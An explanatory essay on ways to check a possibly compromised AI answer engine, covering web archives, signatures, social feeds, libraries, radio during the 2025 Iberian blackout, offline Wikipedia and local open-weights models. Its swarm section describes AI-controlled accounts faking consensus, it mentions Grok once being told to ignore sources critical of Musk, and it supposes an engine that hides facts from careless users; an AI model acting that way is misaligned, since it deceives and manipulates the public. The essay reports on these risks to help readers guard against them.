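Many news articles are open only to subscribers. Comparing how three newspapers reported the same event may require three subscriptions, and few people will pay for them to check one answer. Official records are more often free, so a regulator's fine against an internet provider is easier to check than a newspaper's investigation of one. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) complains that propaganda circulates freely while much of the best journalism requires a monthly fee. Publishers that lose visitors to AI answers may also feel more pressure to charge their remaining readers.

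Publishers also try to keep out AI companies' crawlers, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers a site does not want. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some publishers also refuse their connections. According to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, the *Financial Times* blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles, including bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive. Such broad blocks can also shut out the small search engines that people might use instead of Google.

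The Internet Archive is a US nonprofit library. Its Wayback Machine has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and now holds more than a trillion. In January 2026, two journalists at Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Archive. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) raised the total to 382 in May, including 342 local outlets. Most belong to large chains such as USA Today Co. and McClatchy.

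The increase from 241 to 382 probably overstates how fast the blocking spread, because the journalists had also added crawlers to their list and checked sites outside the original database. Some of the blocks may also have no effect. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that 23 major publications block "ia_archiverbot" and describes it as the Archive's main crawler, but Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use that bot. Other blocks clearly work. *The New York Times* began refusing the Archive's crawlers outright in late 2025, and Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Wayback Machine now shows only an exclusion notice for the *Des Moines Register*.

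Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying. A spokesperson for the *Times* said AI companies were already using its archived articles to compete with it, in breach of copyright. *The Guardian* was most worried about the Archive's programming interface, which would let AI companies collect articles in a structured form. The newspaper limited the Archive's access but did not end it.

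Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these concerns are "understandable, but unfounded". The Internet Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for automated copying. It also points out that no publisher has produced direct evidence that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

"Unfounded" is too strong, since The Next Web cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training sets. But the Archive can restrict bulk downloads and still save each page, while a publisher that blocks the Archive's crawler may leave the public with no independent copy. AI companies may also be able to get the articles elsewhere, so the block is more likely to hurt readers than AI companies.

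Gaps in web archives can come from the archives themselves as well as from publishers. beSpacific's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* reports that the number of saved copies of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October 2025, after a breakdown in some of the Internet Archive's projects.

### Showing that a page has changed

Suppose a newspaper reports the provider's fine in March and quietly deletes the paragraph in June. A customer who checks the newspaper in July finds no mention of the fine and concludes that an answer engine is right to leave it out. A copy that the Wayback Machine saved in March would show the original wording and the date, and anyone could compare it with the current page. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a news story first appeared.

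Such copies can also clear someone of a false accusation. In 2018 President Trump complained that Google's homepage had not featured his State of the Union speech. Google disproved this with a copy of the page from the Wayback Machine, according to beSpacific.

The Internet Archive is helping to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027 to preserve their own work, which will save articles that might otherwise disappear. But Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*, argues for copies held by a third party, because a publisher that wanted to hide a change could alter its own archive too.

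An archived copy shows only what a site sent to the Internet Archive's crawler at one moment, which may differ from the page the site shows to people. If the crawler visited in March and September and a paragraph disappeared in between, the copies don't show when it was removed. Many pages have no archived copy. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared within a decade, and an Internet Archive analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved only about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample.

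### What a digital signature can prove

A publisher can make its pages harder to falsify by signing them. It runs the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code and gives a different code if even one letter changes. It then signs the code with a secret key. Readers' software repeats the calculation and checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the text hasn't changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. The US Government Publishing Office signs electronic copies of federal laws this way.

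The secure connection that browsers use for most websites protects a page on its way to the reader, but it doesn't let the reader prove to someone else later what the site sent. A signed page stays verifiable wherever the copy is kept. If a newspaper had signed its March article, any customer who saved it could prove in July that the newspaper had published the paragraph about the fine, without having to trust the Archive.

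A digital signature can't prove that the text is true or complete, or that a person wrote it. A newspaper can sign a slanted or machine-written article, and it can later delete a paragraph and sign the new version. The first signature then proves what the newspaper originally published, but only if somebody kept the earlier copy. The date needs separate proof, such as a timestamp from an independent service, because a publisher can put any date in a document before signing it. Readers also need a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to which publisher, or a forger could sign a fake article with their own key and pass it off as the publisher's.

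A publisher's signature is of little use once an answer engine has reworded the text, because the signature covers only the original wording. If the engine quoted signed passages word for word, software could check each quotation, but the engine would still select which passages to show.

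## Social networks and asking other people

Other people can supply information that never passed through an answer engine. A neighbor who uses the same internet provider, for example, knows about its outages from experience. People can get this kind of information by scrolling through a public feed such as Facebook's or X's, searching a forum such as Reddit for past answers, or messaging someone they know.

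| | Public feed | Forum search | Message to an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects what the user sees | The platform's ranking system | A search engine, then members' votes and moderators | The user picks the person, who decides what to tell |
| How the user knows who is speaking | An account name, a follower count, perhaps a badge | A pseudonym and its posting history | Shared history, a voice or a face |
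| How a warning spreads | Quickly and widely, if the ranking favors it | It waits in a thread until someone searches for it | From person to person |

People who never check anything may still be corrected by a warning in their social media feeds. Forum readers have to search for information, but they can use old threads. Threads from 2019, for example, can't contain answers copied from ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. Warnings usually spread least far through private messages. If each person who hears a warning tells an average of 0.8 new people, one person's warning reaches about four others before it stops spreading (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4). It keeps spreading only if the average is above 1.

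### How many people get news from feeds

Social media and video networks have become the most common way to get news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54% of people used them for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organizations' own websites and apps. This was the first time the networks had led on average across all the countries surveyed.

Social networks lead television and news sites as a source of news mainly because the others have declined. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in 2021 the networks were at 56%, slightly higher than now, while television was at 64% and news sites and apps at 63%. But people do depend on the networks more. The share who call them their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% in five years, and the share who get news nowhere else has doubled since 2020, to 12%.

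Someone who switches from an answer engine to a social media feed still relies on an algorithm to choose what they see. The company behind the feed can also change how much news it contains. Facebook showed its users less news for several years, and then Meta announced in 2025 that it would show more. The Reuters Institute thinks this probably contributed to the three-point rise in the networks' use for news over the past year. Companies that run feeds often own answer engines too. Google runs YouTube and Gemini, and Elon Musk controls X and Grok, so a compromise of all of one company's systems could affect both a user's feed and their chatbot.

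Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news only when they are on the platform for other reasons. Feeds are therefore better for spreading a warning than for answering a particular question. People may not believe the warning, though, since only 22% trust news on social media, about the same as the 20% who trust chatbots' answers.

### How AI accounts could fake agreement

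People often judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI-controlled accounts could exploit this habit. Their paper, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

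Suppose an internet provider's publicist ran 200 such accounts in local online groups. For months they would chat about parking and schools. When a real customer mentioned that the regulator had fined the provider, thirty of them would describe excellent service, each in a different style, and like one another's posts so the platform would show them to more people.

The trick works because readers assume the accounts belong to independent people. If a reader thinks the provider is equally likely to be good or bad, and each commenter has a 60% chance of being right, then praise from five independent commenters should raise the reader's confidence that the provider is good to 88%. If one honest person ran all five accounts, the right figure would be 60%, and if the publicist ran them, the praise should not change the reader's confidence at all.

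Human staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so this finding doesn't prove that it failed. Language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

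The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has also copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main audience is the crawlers that collect text for language models. If so, the same campaign could plant a claim in both an answer engine and the places people go to check it, which would raise the shared-error rate, c.

None of these examples meets the full definition of a swarm. The idea that one operator could run thousands of convincing personas, work them into communities and manufacture a consensus is a projection, and the paper describes the harms to democracy as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper about Africa, still calls the infiltration of online communities a "plausible scenario". The technology for such infiltration largely exists, but there is much less evidence that it would change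 many minds.

Detecting a swarm would be difficult because existing methods look for accounts that behave too much alike. Platforms may also not try hard to detect one, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

### Machine-written text and bots on Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) estimated how much of the text on Reddit already comes from language models. They ran a statistical detector on nine million long comments posted in 51 subreddits (Reddit communities) between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector's estimated probability was 99% or more.

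By this strict standard, machine-written comments were rare overall but reached 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in r/askscience, a forum for science questions, that July. In r/politics they never exceeded 1.3%. The true figures are probably higher, since lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate. The data are also two years old.

Readers' votes did little to filter out machine-written comments on Reddit. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human and machine-written comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month. The scores showed no consistent difference in 76 cases, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26.

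The detector can't distinguish a propaganda campaign from a student pasting in ChatGPT's answer, so these results are not evidence of swarms. But pasted answers are also a problem, because someone who doubts ChatGPT and turns to a forum or a search engine can end up with ChatGPT's own answer.

Counts of bots (automated accounts) seem more reassuring. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 bots and found that the number active peaked during the pandemic and began falling in early 2022. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, is now about ten times as active as all the others combined.

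However, the researchers found these bots through websites where Reddit users rate them as good or bad, so the sample consists mainly of openly automated, helpful accounts and would miss bots that passed for people. Sun and colleagues warn that the decline doesn't show that automation has decreased, and that language models may have made bots harder to recognize. They also mention reports of a Reddit experiment, criticized as unethical, that used accounts with machine-written posts.

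Reddit has some protection against fake accounts. Anyone can read an account's posting history, volunteers moderate the subreddits, and members can vote a comment down. A reader deciding whether to trust a stranger's review of an internet provider can at least see whether the stranger has spent years discussing other things. A patient swarm of fake accounts would build up such histories too, but that takes time and money.

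### When people suspect everything

In the subreddit r/RealOrAI, people post photos, videos and digital art for others to judge as real or AI-made. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the community. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the community's verdicts with the posters' answers on 285 of these tests from May 2025 onward.

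The community was right 72% of the time. It caught 95 of the 119 AI-made items, but also called 55 of the 166 real ones AI. Over the year, it mostly became more suspicious of all items, real or AI-made. The odds of it mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month, but it also seemed to get better at catching AI-made items, so its overall accuracy did not measurably change.

Voting can't correct a bias that most voters share, such as a learned expectation of fakes. Individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time, so if their errors were independent, the majority of three should have been right about 73% of the time. On the 20 posts with exactly three such comments, the majority was right only nine times, and in nine of its eleven mistakes it called a real item AI. Twenty posts is a small sample, and majorities of four or more did much better, at 85%.

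A customer who warns others about an answer engine by posting a photo of the regulator's letter about the fine may find strangers dismissing it as AI-made. Schroeder and colleagues expect manipulators to encourage such dismissals by accusing real people of being bots. Finding where an item came from is a better test than studying how it looks. Only 4% of the reasoned comments traced an item to its source, but 21% of the community's summaries mentioned such evidence, probably because one person who finds the original can settle the question for everyone. A link to the decision on the regulator's own website would help the customer more than supportive comments would.

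### Asking the platform's own chatbot

Many X users check a post by tagging Grok beneath it and asking whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a similar Perplexity bot between February and September 2025. People who do this are using a second answer engine, even though the reply appears in a conversation among people.

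Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because fact-checkers often disagree. Renault and colleagues first found that Grok's ratings matched a human fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that researchers found Grok's answers about that fast-moving conflict inaccurate and contradictory.

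Grok may still be a useful check on ChatGPT, because a different company runs it. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%. When two engines contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But Grok is a poor check on claims about Musk or his companies, because it once had instructions to ignore sources critical of him. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do, so misleading fact-checks from a compromised Grok could be just as persuasive.

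Grok's answers also often lack a source that users can check. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied a sample of requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30% of the answers named or linked a source. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

Because Grok's replies are public, bystanders can catch its mistakes, as they did when it kept bringing up South Africa, but few people see any particular reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes.

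X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note if enough raters with different political views find it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% ever displayed a note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically replied in about a minute.

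X never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and X showed none of them. Yet among the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51% true, so people seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones. If users wrongly doubted a post about the provider's fine, volunteers could not get a supporting note displayed.

AI now also writes many of the notes. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025, and Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown publicly each day. Indicator, which covers online deception, later put the share written by eight bots at half. Human raters still decide which notes appear, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes, and the bots have greatly increased the number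 of posts with a note. But raters can judge only the notes that are submitted, and several bots using the same language model could all miss the same false claim.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

One response to fake accounts is proof of personhood, a credential showing that a human holds the account. Some schemes also try to limit each person to one credential. To get one, a person might show an identity document, have their face or iris scanned, or ask existing members to vouch for them. Cryptography can then let the platform confirm that the credential is valid without learning the person's name.

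This would make swarms harder to run, because an operator with 200 accounts would need 200 people's credentials. Schroeder and colleagues consider it one of the more promising defenses, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric scans threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who may have the most important warnings. Reddit has already tightened its rules on accounts, and Sun and colleagues cite a March 2026 news report saying it might ask to see some users' faces.

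A credential also doesn't show whether a person wrote their own words. About 2% of active users posted all the machine-generated comments that La Cava and colleagues found on Reddit. Many of them were presumably real people using a chatbot, who would still qualify for a credential.

### Asking someone the user knows

Users can recognize friends, relatives and colleagues from years of shared history, without a credential, and can check what they said by calling a known number or asking again in person. An attacker who wants to mislead people through their friends has to impersonate or deceive each friend separately. Language models make this easier because they can imitate a person's writing from a hijacked account, but with the same effort an attacker could reach thousands of people by posting to a public group. Friends also have a reason to be careful, because bad advice could damage the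 friendship.

The user can also ask a friend follow-up questions. A neighbor who reports eleven outages can describe what happened each evening, and the user may remember some of the same evenings. The case for relying on friends is based mostly on reasoning like this, because researchers can't easily observe private conversations.

The main weakness of asking friends is that they often don't know the answer. Most people know someone with an opinion about their internet provider, but few know anyone who reads the regulator's decisions. The correction formula's r, the chance of reaching a working channel, is therefore high for everyday experience and low for specialist facts, unless the user knows a pharmacist or a lawyer. Friends also tend to share the user's outlook, so they may not notice a slant they both agree with.

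Friends are not an independent check if they all asked the same answer engine. Suppose the engine always omits the fine, so friends who ask it never learn of the fine, while friends who use other sources miss it 10% of the time. If one friend in five uses the engine, the chance that three friends all miss the fine is about 2% (0.28³). If four in five use it, the chance is 55% (0.82³). These figures assume that friends choose their sources independently, but people often copy one another's habits, so the real risk could be higher.

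The user would probably not notice the difference, because all three friends are sincere and may not mention the engine. Their agreement could leave the user more confident than the original answer did, as a swarm's agreement would, even though nobody has faked anything. This is probably still uncommon for news, because most people don't get news from chatbots. It is more likely for questions about products or health, where a friend who doesn't know may ask ChatGPT and pass on the reply.

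Asking "How do you know?" helps to separate these cases. Someone who answers "Mine went down twice last week" is giving independent evidence, but someone who answers "I looked it up" should be asked where. Friends who use the same engine can also compare its answers. If it distorts answers only for people who seldom check, a careful friend may get a fact that was missing from the user's answer. But if it leaves the fine out for everyone, their answers will match, and they will need someone who learned about the fine another way.

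## Print, libraries, broadcast and stored copies

If a newspaper reported the internet provider's fine in its March print edition, the report is still there in July, even if someone has since deleted the paragraph from the website. Changing an online system doesn't alter a book, a recording or a saved file, so anyone trying to hide the fine completely would have to track down every copy.

Another advantage of print over an answer engine is that everyone who buys the same edition reads the same words, so nobody can show a distorted version only to careless readers. FM radio shares this advantage because a transmitter can't detect who is listening, but a live broadcast can't be consulted later unless someone records it.

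These protections start only when somebody makes the copy, so a guidebook written with ChatGPT's help still contains ChatGPT's errors. Copies also go out of date, at a rate that depends on the subject. If 5% of the facts in a field change each year, about 77% of the facts in a five-year-old book are still correct (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If 30% change each year, only about 17% are.

An out-of-date source can seem to confirm a false answer. A drug handbook printed in early 2024 could not mention the link between semaglutide and NAION, so it would seem to support an answer engine that denied the link. Such a source raises the shared-error rate, c, even though it has no connection with the engine.

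| Route | How current it is | What it covers | Time per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book or newspaper | Fixed at printing | What its editors chose | Minutes at home, longer with a trip | Free in a library |
| Library reference desk | As current as the librarian's sources | Almost any subject | Minutes to days | Free to the user |
| Radio or television | Minutes to hours old | A few stories, the same for everyone | A wait for the next bulletin | Free with a working set |
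| Call or visit to an office | Up to date | That office's own work | Minutes to days | Nothing, or a professional's fee |
| Downloaded Wikipedia | Fixed at the date of the copy | General knowledge | Seconds | Free after the download |

### Printed works and reference desks

US public libraries hold about 639 million printed items, nearly two for each person they serve, judging by averages in the federal Institute of Museum and Library Services' *Public Libraries Survey Fiscal Year 2024 Data Documentation and Users Guide* (2026). Library staff helped people find information roughly 145 million times in fiscal year 2024. That total is approximate because half of the libraries estimated their counts from typical weeks.

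That is less than one question a year for every two people. If everyone took one doubtful answer a month to a librarian, the number of questions would rise about 28-fold, and most libraries could not cope. The median library system has four full-time-equivalent staff and is open about 44 hours a week. A ten-minute question costs roughly $9 to answer, based on library spending of about $109,000 a year per full-time post, including buildings and books.

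Visits to US public libraries have fallen. IMLS's *Public Libraries Survey* records 1.5 billion in 2012. Publishers Weekly's *The Quiet Crisis Facing U.S. Public Libraries* gives totals of about 1.25 billion in 2019 and 671 million in 2022. Visits had recovered to about 869 million by fiscal 2024, based on the average for that year. *Reference in urban public libraries* (2023), a survey of large US city systems, found that most still had a reference desk but were getting fewer questions. The American Library Association (2025) reports that 18% of public libraries had lost staff positions in the year before its 2024 survey.

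People don't always have to visit a library to use its services. In fiscal 2022, 57% of libraries offered virtual reference services because of the pandemic, down from 82% two years earlier, according to IMLS's *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026). Many libraries also subscribe to databases of newspaper and journal articles, which can give people access to some paywalled material. About three-quarters of US library systems offer research databases through their state.

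However, the librarian may use an answer engine too. SJSU iSchool's *How Librarians Are Using Generative AI* reports that two-thirds of 272 librarians surveyed used generative AI at work, most commonly ChatGPT and similar text tools, and that some used it to support reference services. Libraries as institutions have moved more slowly. In Clarivate's *Pulse of the Library 2026*, only 3% of libraries were actively implementing AI, and 30% were not pursuing it or had no plans to. Clarivate sells AI products to libraries, so it has an interest in making them look behind. Among the public libraries surveyed, nearly all of them American, 67% had no defined position on AI, so whether a reader's question goes to an answer engine probably depends on which librarian is at the desk.

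A reader who doubts ChatGPT should therefore ask the librarian for the book or record itself, not just the answer. Even then, the book may be machine-written, though books printed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are less likely to be. Librarians quoted in Jane Friedman's *AI and Libraries* complain that low-quality AI-generated work is filling their catalogs and that removing it takes staff time. About 34% of the librarians in the survey she describes are ethically opposed to using AI, so many would probably be glad to help someone avoid it.

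AI could also influence which printed books library users find, though the books themselves would stay the same. *Key highlights from the 2025 Ithaka S+R US Library Survey* (2026) reports that 74% of US college library leaders expect AI in their discovery systems, the software that searches a library's holdings, and 49% expect library chatbots.

### Asking a professional or an office

The regulator's staff can confirm by phone whether they fined the provider. Callers can ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a book, and get unpublished facts, such as what the provider has recorded about their own line.

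The caller first has to know which office to ask. Libraries help with this, mostly informally. Goek (2026) found in *Public Library Services for Strong Communities Report* that 77.7% of US public libraries refer people to social services and 55.5% help veterans. Only about a fifth of libraries responded, although Goek weighted the results to represent all of them.

The caller also needs the right number. A compromised answer engine could give an impostor's number, but using one printed on a bill, a bank card or a medicine package avoids this risk.

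Getting through may take several attempts. A second call helps less than it would if the calls were independent, because a line that is busy at ten o'clock is often still busy at eleven. If each call independently had a 60% chance of success, two would give 84% (1 − 0.4²). This route would be slowest when people needed it most, such as during a scandal about false medical answers, when thousands of people might call the same pharmacies at once.

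An AI system may answer the call, and callers can't easily tell which company's model it uses. If the same model runs the answer engine, the call is a poor check on the engine's answers. Callers can ask for a person, or ask for the date and reference number of the regulator's decision and look it up. A person may also be reading from a screen that an AI tool has filled in, so it helps to ask where the information comes from.

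### Wikipedia on a hard drive

Kiwix is a free program for reading websites without an internet connection. It opens ZIM files, each a compressed copy of a whole site or a selection of its pages. The August 2025 copy of English Wikipedia takes up 111 gigabytes with pictures and 43 without, as GalacticStone noted in *Kiwix updated the English version of Wikipedia .ZIM files* (2025), a post on a Linux forum. On a 50-megabit connection, the larger file takes about five hours to download and the smaller one about two. Kiwix recommends torrents, which resume where they stopped if the connection fails.

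Updates can be many months apart. Before the August 2025 copy came out, the newest one was from 2024. A ZIM file's name normally includes the website, the language, and the year and month. According to Kiwix, "nopic" in the name means most pictures are missing, and "mini" means the file has only part of the text, probably the first section of each article. Someone who downloads a "mini" file by mistake might find an article on a drug but not its section on side effects.

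To search, the user opens the file in Kiwix and types a title or a few words. The program looks for matching articles on the user's own device, so no company sees the query or chooses the results. No language model interprets the question, so "semaglutide" will work better than "Is my injection bad for my eyes?" The user can, however, set up a local model to read such files.

A checksum is a hash code, like the one a publisher signs to protect an article, and it shows whether a downloaded file is an exact copy. Wikipedia's *Version 0.8/downloads*, for example, lists a 64-character code beside the link to an older selection of articles. To check a file, the user:

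1. copies the published SHA-256 code for that exact file;
2. calculates the code of the downloaded file, by typing "sha256sum" and the file's name on Linux, "shasum -a 256" and the name on a Mac, or "certutil -hashfile", the name and "SHA256" on Windows;
3. compares the two codes, which should match in every character.

An attacker who controlled the download site could replace both the file and its code. It is safer to get the code from somewhere else, such as a friend who downloaded the same file months ago. If the two codes match, both friends have the same encyclopedia, so neither has received a version made specially for them. Matching codes don't show that the articles are true. If a vandal had changed an article just before Kiwix copied it, every copy would contain the false version.

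### Radio, television and the Iberian power cut

Television still reaches about as many people with news as social media does, but a bulletin covers only a few stories, and a regional provider's fine might not be among them. Journalists can also pick up errors from an answer engine. If a reporter used one to check the fine and the answer omitted it, the story might never air. A false statement on air is easier to catch than a missing story, because the whole audience hears it, including people who know the facts.

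When a power cut hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, radio stations stayed on air with generators and broadcast special programs for hours, according to The Fix's *Spain-Portugal blackouts* (2025). Most mobile networks failed within an hour or two, as RedTech's *Radio shines in the blackout* reports, and home internet connections failed too. Portugal needed 12 hours to restore its power supply and Spain 16, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

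Spain's public polling institute, CIS, interviewed 1,752 people over the next two days. According to its report, *El 88,2% valora positivamente el comportamiento cívico durante el apagón* (2025), 62.1% had listened to the radio to find out what was going on. Only 49.6% already had a battery-powered set, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one that day. At least 9% must therefore have listened some other way, such as in a car or on a neighbor's set. Cridland's *Emergency radio listening* cites audience figures showing that listening peaked nearly six hours after the power cut, between 6:00 and 6:30 p.m., when one in four people over 14 were tuned in.

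Radio gave people continuous updates while they had no other way to follow events, and 89.2% of listeners rated their station's information positively. But stations had trouble reaching their reporters, and 59.6% of the people surveyed thought the government had not told them enough. Of those, 38.4% wanted to know more about the cause and 26.3% wanted to know when the power would return.

No channel could have told them the cause that day, because nobody knew it. Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) described the initial trigger as still uncertain two days later. Investigators issued a preliminary report in October 2025, according to Euronews (2026). The final report followed on March 20, 2026, nearly eleven months after the power cut. Investigators concluded that many factors combined, including poor voltage control and power plants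 disconnecting in quick succession, according to a summary by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

False explanations spread much faster. About 20 minutes into the power cut, people in Portugal were sharing a fake CNN story that blamed a Russian cyberattack, according to research from the Lisbon university ISCTE reported in Menos Fios' *Russian cyberattack is hypothesis behind blackout that affected Europe*. The researchers thought the lack of official information in the first hours had helped such stories spread. In the CIS survey, 26.6% of people blamed a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack, though the figures don't show whether radio listeners were less likely to do so.

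Losing internet access probably wasn't the main reason people believed false explanations of the power cut. *Majorities of the Spanish and UK public exposed to climate disinformation* (Monzón, 2025) reports a survey in which 70% of Spaniards believed at least one false story about the cause, but so did 60% of Britons, whose power had stayed on. CAAD, the campaign coalition behind the survey, counts "renewable energy failures" among the false claims, so the percentages depend partly on which explanations it classed as false.

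The power cut shows that radio works when everything else visibly fails. A compromised answer engine would be a harder test, because people might need a warning to look for another channel, and nobody in Madrid did. Listening still required a radio, and 46.8% of people neither owned one nor got one that day. An offline copy of Wikipedia requires even more preparation, because its 43 gigabytes have to be downloaded before the connection fails.

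### Which questions these routes can settle

Books and stored copies are best for facts that rarely change. Web pages give conflicting answers to the earlier question about elephants and dolphins, but a good encyclopedia from any recent year could have settled it.

Local sources are usually better for local facts, which may never appear in a book or an encyclopedia. A neighbor can confirm an outage, a clinic can give its opening hours, and local radio can report which roads are closed.

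Recent events are harder to check. The August 2025 copy of Wikipedia can't include a fine from March 2026, and radio may not mention it. A call to the regulator would still settle the question, because the regulator made the decision and keeps a record of it. When the facts are still unclear, as with the cause of the power cut, even a good source can only report that they are unknown.

Answering a specialized question often takes a book that the nearest library lacks. The median US library system has about 26,000 printed items. Libraries received about 71 million items on loan from other libraries in fiscal 2024, but a loan can take days to arrive, and few people would wait that long to check an answer they only partly doubt.

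Answering a personal question requires knowing the person's circumstances. A handbook can list a drug's side effects, but a patient deciding whether to stop taking it needs advice from a doctor or pharmacist who knows their history. For a decision like that, the advice is usually worth the wait and the fee.

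## What a locally run open-weights model can check

Like a stored encyclopedia, a local model works on the user's computer without an internet connection, but it can answer questions in ordinary language instead of only returning articles that match the user's words. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's account of a drug or an internet provider can ask a local model the same question without any company learning what they asked. The answer still comes from a language model rather than an official record, and the model has to be small enough to run on the user's machine.

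### Fitting a model into memory

The user first downloads the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, from a public site such as Hugging Face. A program such as Ollama then loads the weights and runs the model, as Clyburn explains in *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (2026).

The weights need to fit in memory, preferably that of a graphics card, which runs a model much faster than an ordinary processor. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB, more than the 24 or 32 GB on top gaming cards.

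Quantization shrinks the weights by rounding these numbers. At 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values. The model becomes somewhat less accurate, but its weights take up a quarter of the space, or 13.5 GB (27 billion × 0.5 bytes).

The card has to hold more than the model's weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a typical memory budget in August 2025. In practice a 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the weights take 14.6 GB. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words) takes another 7.1 GB, and the supporting software takes 2.1 GB. The total is 23.8 GB, which just fits on a 24 GB card. By the same method, a 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

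| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Download at 50 megabits per second | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 11 minutes | Many laptops |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 36 minutes | A 24 GB gaming card |
| 40 billion | 20 GB | 53 minutes | A 32 GB gaming card |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 62 hours | A data-center server |

Long replies lower these limits. Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens of text would take about 16 GB of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model would then need nearly 33 GB, too much even for the larger card, unless it used one of several techniques for storing the text more compactly.

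The last row of the table is Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so 1.4 TB is its normal size. Fitting it in memory would take 59 gaming cards with 24 GB each. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters. A home computer could keep most of a large model in ordinary memory or on disk, but it would then answer much more slowly.

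### How far behind local models are

News that open-weights models have nearly caught up usually refers to models like Kimi K3, which hardly anyone can run at home. Epoch AI compared the best open-weights models of any size with the best closed models, whose owners don't publish the weights. Between January and May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average, up from three months in an earlier estimate. For the four-month figure, an open model counts as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. The gap is six months if the open model has to score higher.

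A newer estimate is slightly smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. The best American open-weights model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

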